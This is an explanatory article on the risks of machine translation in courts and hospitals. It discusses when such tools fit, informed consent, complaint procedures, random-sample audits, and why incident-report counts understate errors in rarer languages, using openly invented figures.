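Spulak recommends that courts never use machine translation in the courtroom, to convey legal or procedural information, or for long or complex conversations. It may be suitable for directions to a bathroom, referrals to other services, or finding out roughly what somebody needs. Even directions can be risky, since a person sent to the wrong courtroom may miss a hearing. Courts may also use it to draft documents that a professional legal translator will review, as Orange County's court does.

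Spulak wants courts to train staff to notice when a simple conversation becomes complicated. In the DUI exchange, the request for a document might have seemed simple, but the clerk should have called an interpreter once the person mentioned a lawyer and a new case. The Judicial Council of California did produce training on when to use the app, but its *Notice and Agenda of Open Electronic Meeting* (2025) lists the training as completed only in October 2025, about four years after the app came into use and six months before it closed.

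Staff may not recognise a problem even with training. Employees of the National Center watched a court pilot in which the software often translated "court" as a place for playing sports. Members of the public were confused, and the staff did not understand why because they could not read the translations.

Spulak also recommends informed consent for in-person conversations. People should receive professionally translated information about the tool's limits and what happens to their data, and should be able to refuse data storage. The guide cites the SAFE-AI Task Force, which writes guidelines for AI interpreting and recommends that people be able to decline the AI and be confident that a human will help them within a reasonable time.

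Real consent is hard to get when a tool is used as a last resort. If a court uses the app only when no interpreter is available, a person who refuses may have to leave without help. Someone who agrees under those conditions wants some help but may not have accepted the risk of a wrong answer. However, 10 of the 18 people in the California staff survey also reported using a telephone interpreting line. Their courts could have offered a real choice, though under the Council's rule they should often have used the telephone first.

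### A complaint about a missing "not"

Spulak lists six things that a complaints procedure should settle. Here they are applied to the discharge sheet.

| What the procedure should settle | A workable answer for the hospital |
|---|---|
| How to complain | By telephone in Vietnamese, using a number on the sheet |
| Who decides | A patient safety officer from outside the ward |
| What information counts | The full translation record and the patient's treatment notes |
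| How to submit evidence | The family can send a photograph of the sheet |
| What redress is possible | Urgent medical advice, a corrected sheet, an apology and, where appropriate, compensation |
| How the person learns the outcome | A letter in Vietnamese that a qualified translator has checked |

A patient who is still taking ibuprofen needs medical advice within minutes, so that should come before the hospital establishes who was responsible. Spulak adds that neither using the procedure nor ignoring it should limit anyone's right to sue or appeal. Courts also need to decide how to store the original and translated text, or the person judging the complaint may have nothing to examine.

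Even a good procedure depends on somebody noticing the error. Unless a Spanish-speaking lawyer or relative saw the English side of the DUI exchange, the person at the counter had no reason to suspect a translation problem and might have blamed the court, their lawyer or themselves.

An institution therefore cannot wait for complaints. It could have a bilingual person read a random sample of exchanges in each language. If 5% of exchanges contain a serious error, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one, though the reader must still recognise it. A court may have fewer than 60 exchanges a year in a rare language, and could then check them all.

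### What incident reports can and cannot count

Hospitals and other organisations collect reports of things that go wrong, and some databases do the same for AI. These systems can reveal patterns that no single ward or court would notice, but only if people can find the relevant reports. If a hospital files the patient's bleeding stomach only under "medication error", a search for translation errors will miss it. Similarly, a court might file the DUI exchange as a complaint about a clerk. A simple test is to enter the discharge sheet as a practice case and see whether a search for translation errors finds it.

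A separate category would be a start, but a count of reports is not an error rate. The number of reports depends on four things:

`reports = N × e × d × r`

Here `N` is the number of translations and `e` is the share with a critical error. `d` is the share of those errors that somebody notices, and `r` is the share of noticed errors that somebody reports. Suppose a hospital has these figures, which are invented:

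| | Spanish | Somali |
|---|---|---|
| Sheets in a year | 10,000 | 500 |
| Sheets with a critical error | 2%, or 200 | 40%, or 200 |
| Errors that somebody notices | 50%, or 100 | 10%, or 20 |
| Noticed errors that somebody reports | 50% | 50% |
| Reports | 50 | 10 |

Each Somali family is 20 times as likely as a Spanish-speaking one to receive a dangerous sheet, but fewer people at the hospital can read Somali, so fewer errors are noticed. A manager who saw only the reports might conclude that Spanish was the bigger problem and spend the money there. The California courts risked the same distortion by reviewing only the Spanish exchanges.

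News reports have a similar limitation. MobileSyrup's *The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes* (2026) reports a large number of errors in the first six months of GCTranslate, the Canadian federal government's tool. The number could be large because the tool is bad, or because civil servants use a reasonable tool very heavily. For readers to tell which, the government would need to publish the number of translations in each language and the results of a random check.

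A useful incident report would include the language, the tool and its version, whether a qualified person reviewed the text, how the error was found, and what harm followed. Reports should also cover errors that reviewers caught in time, because otherwise a hospital with careful reviewers would learn less about its tool than one where patients are injured.

The full California log has an entry for each message, so bilingual readers could estimate the app's error rate in each language from a random sample, which they couldn't do from the advocates' selected examples. If the Council has kept the full log, its accuracy review could begin with past conversations.
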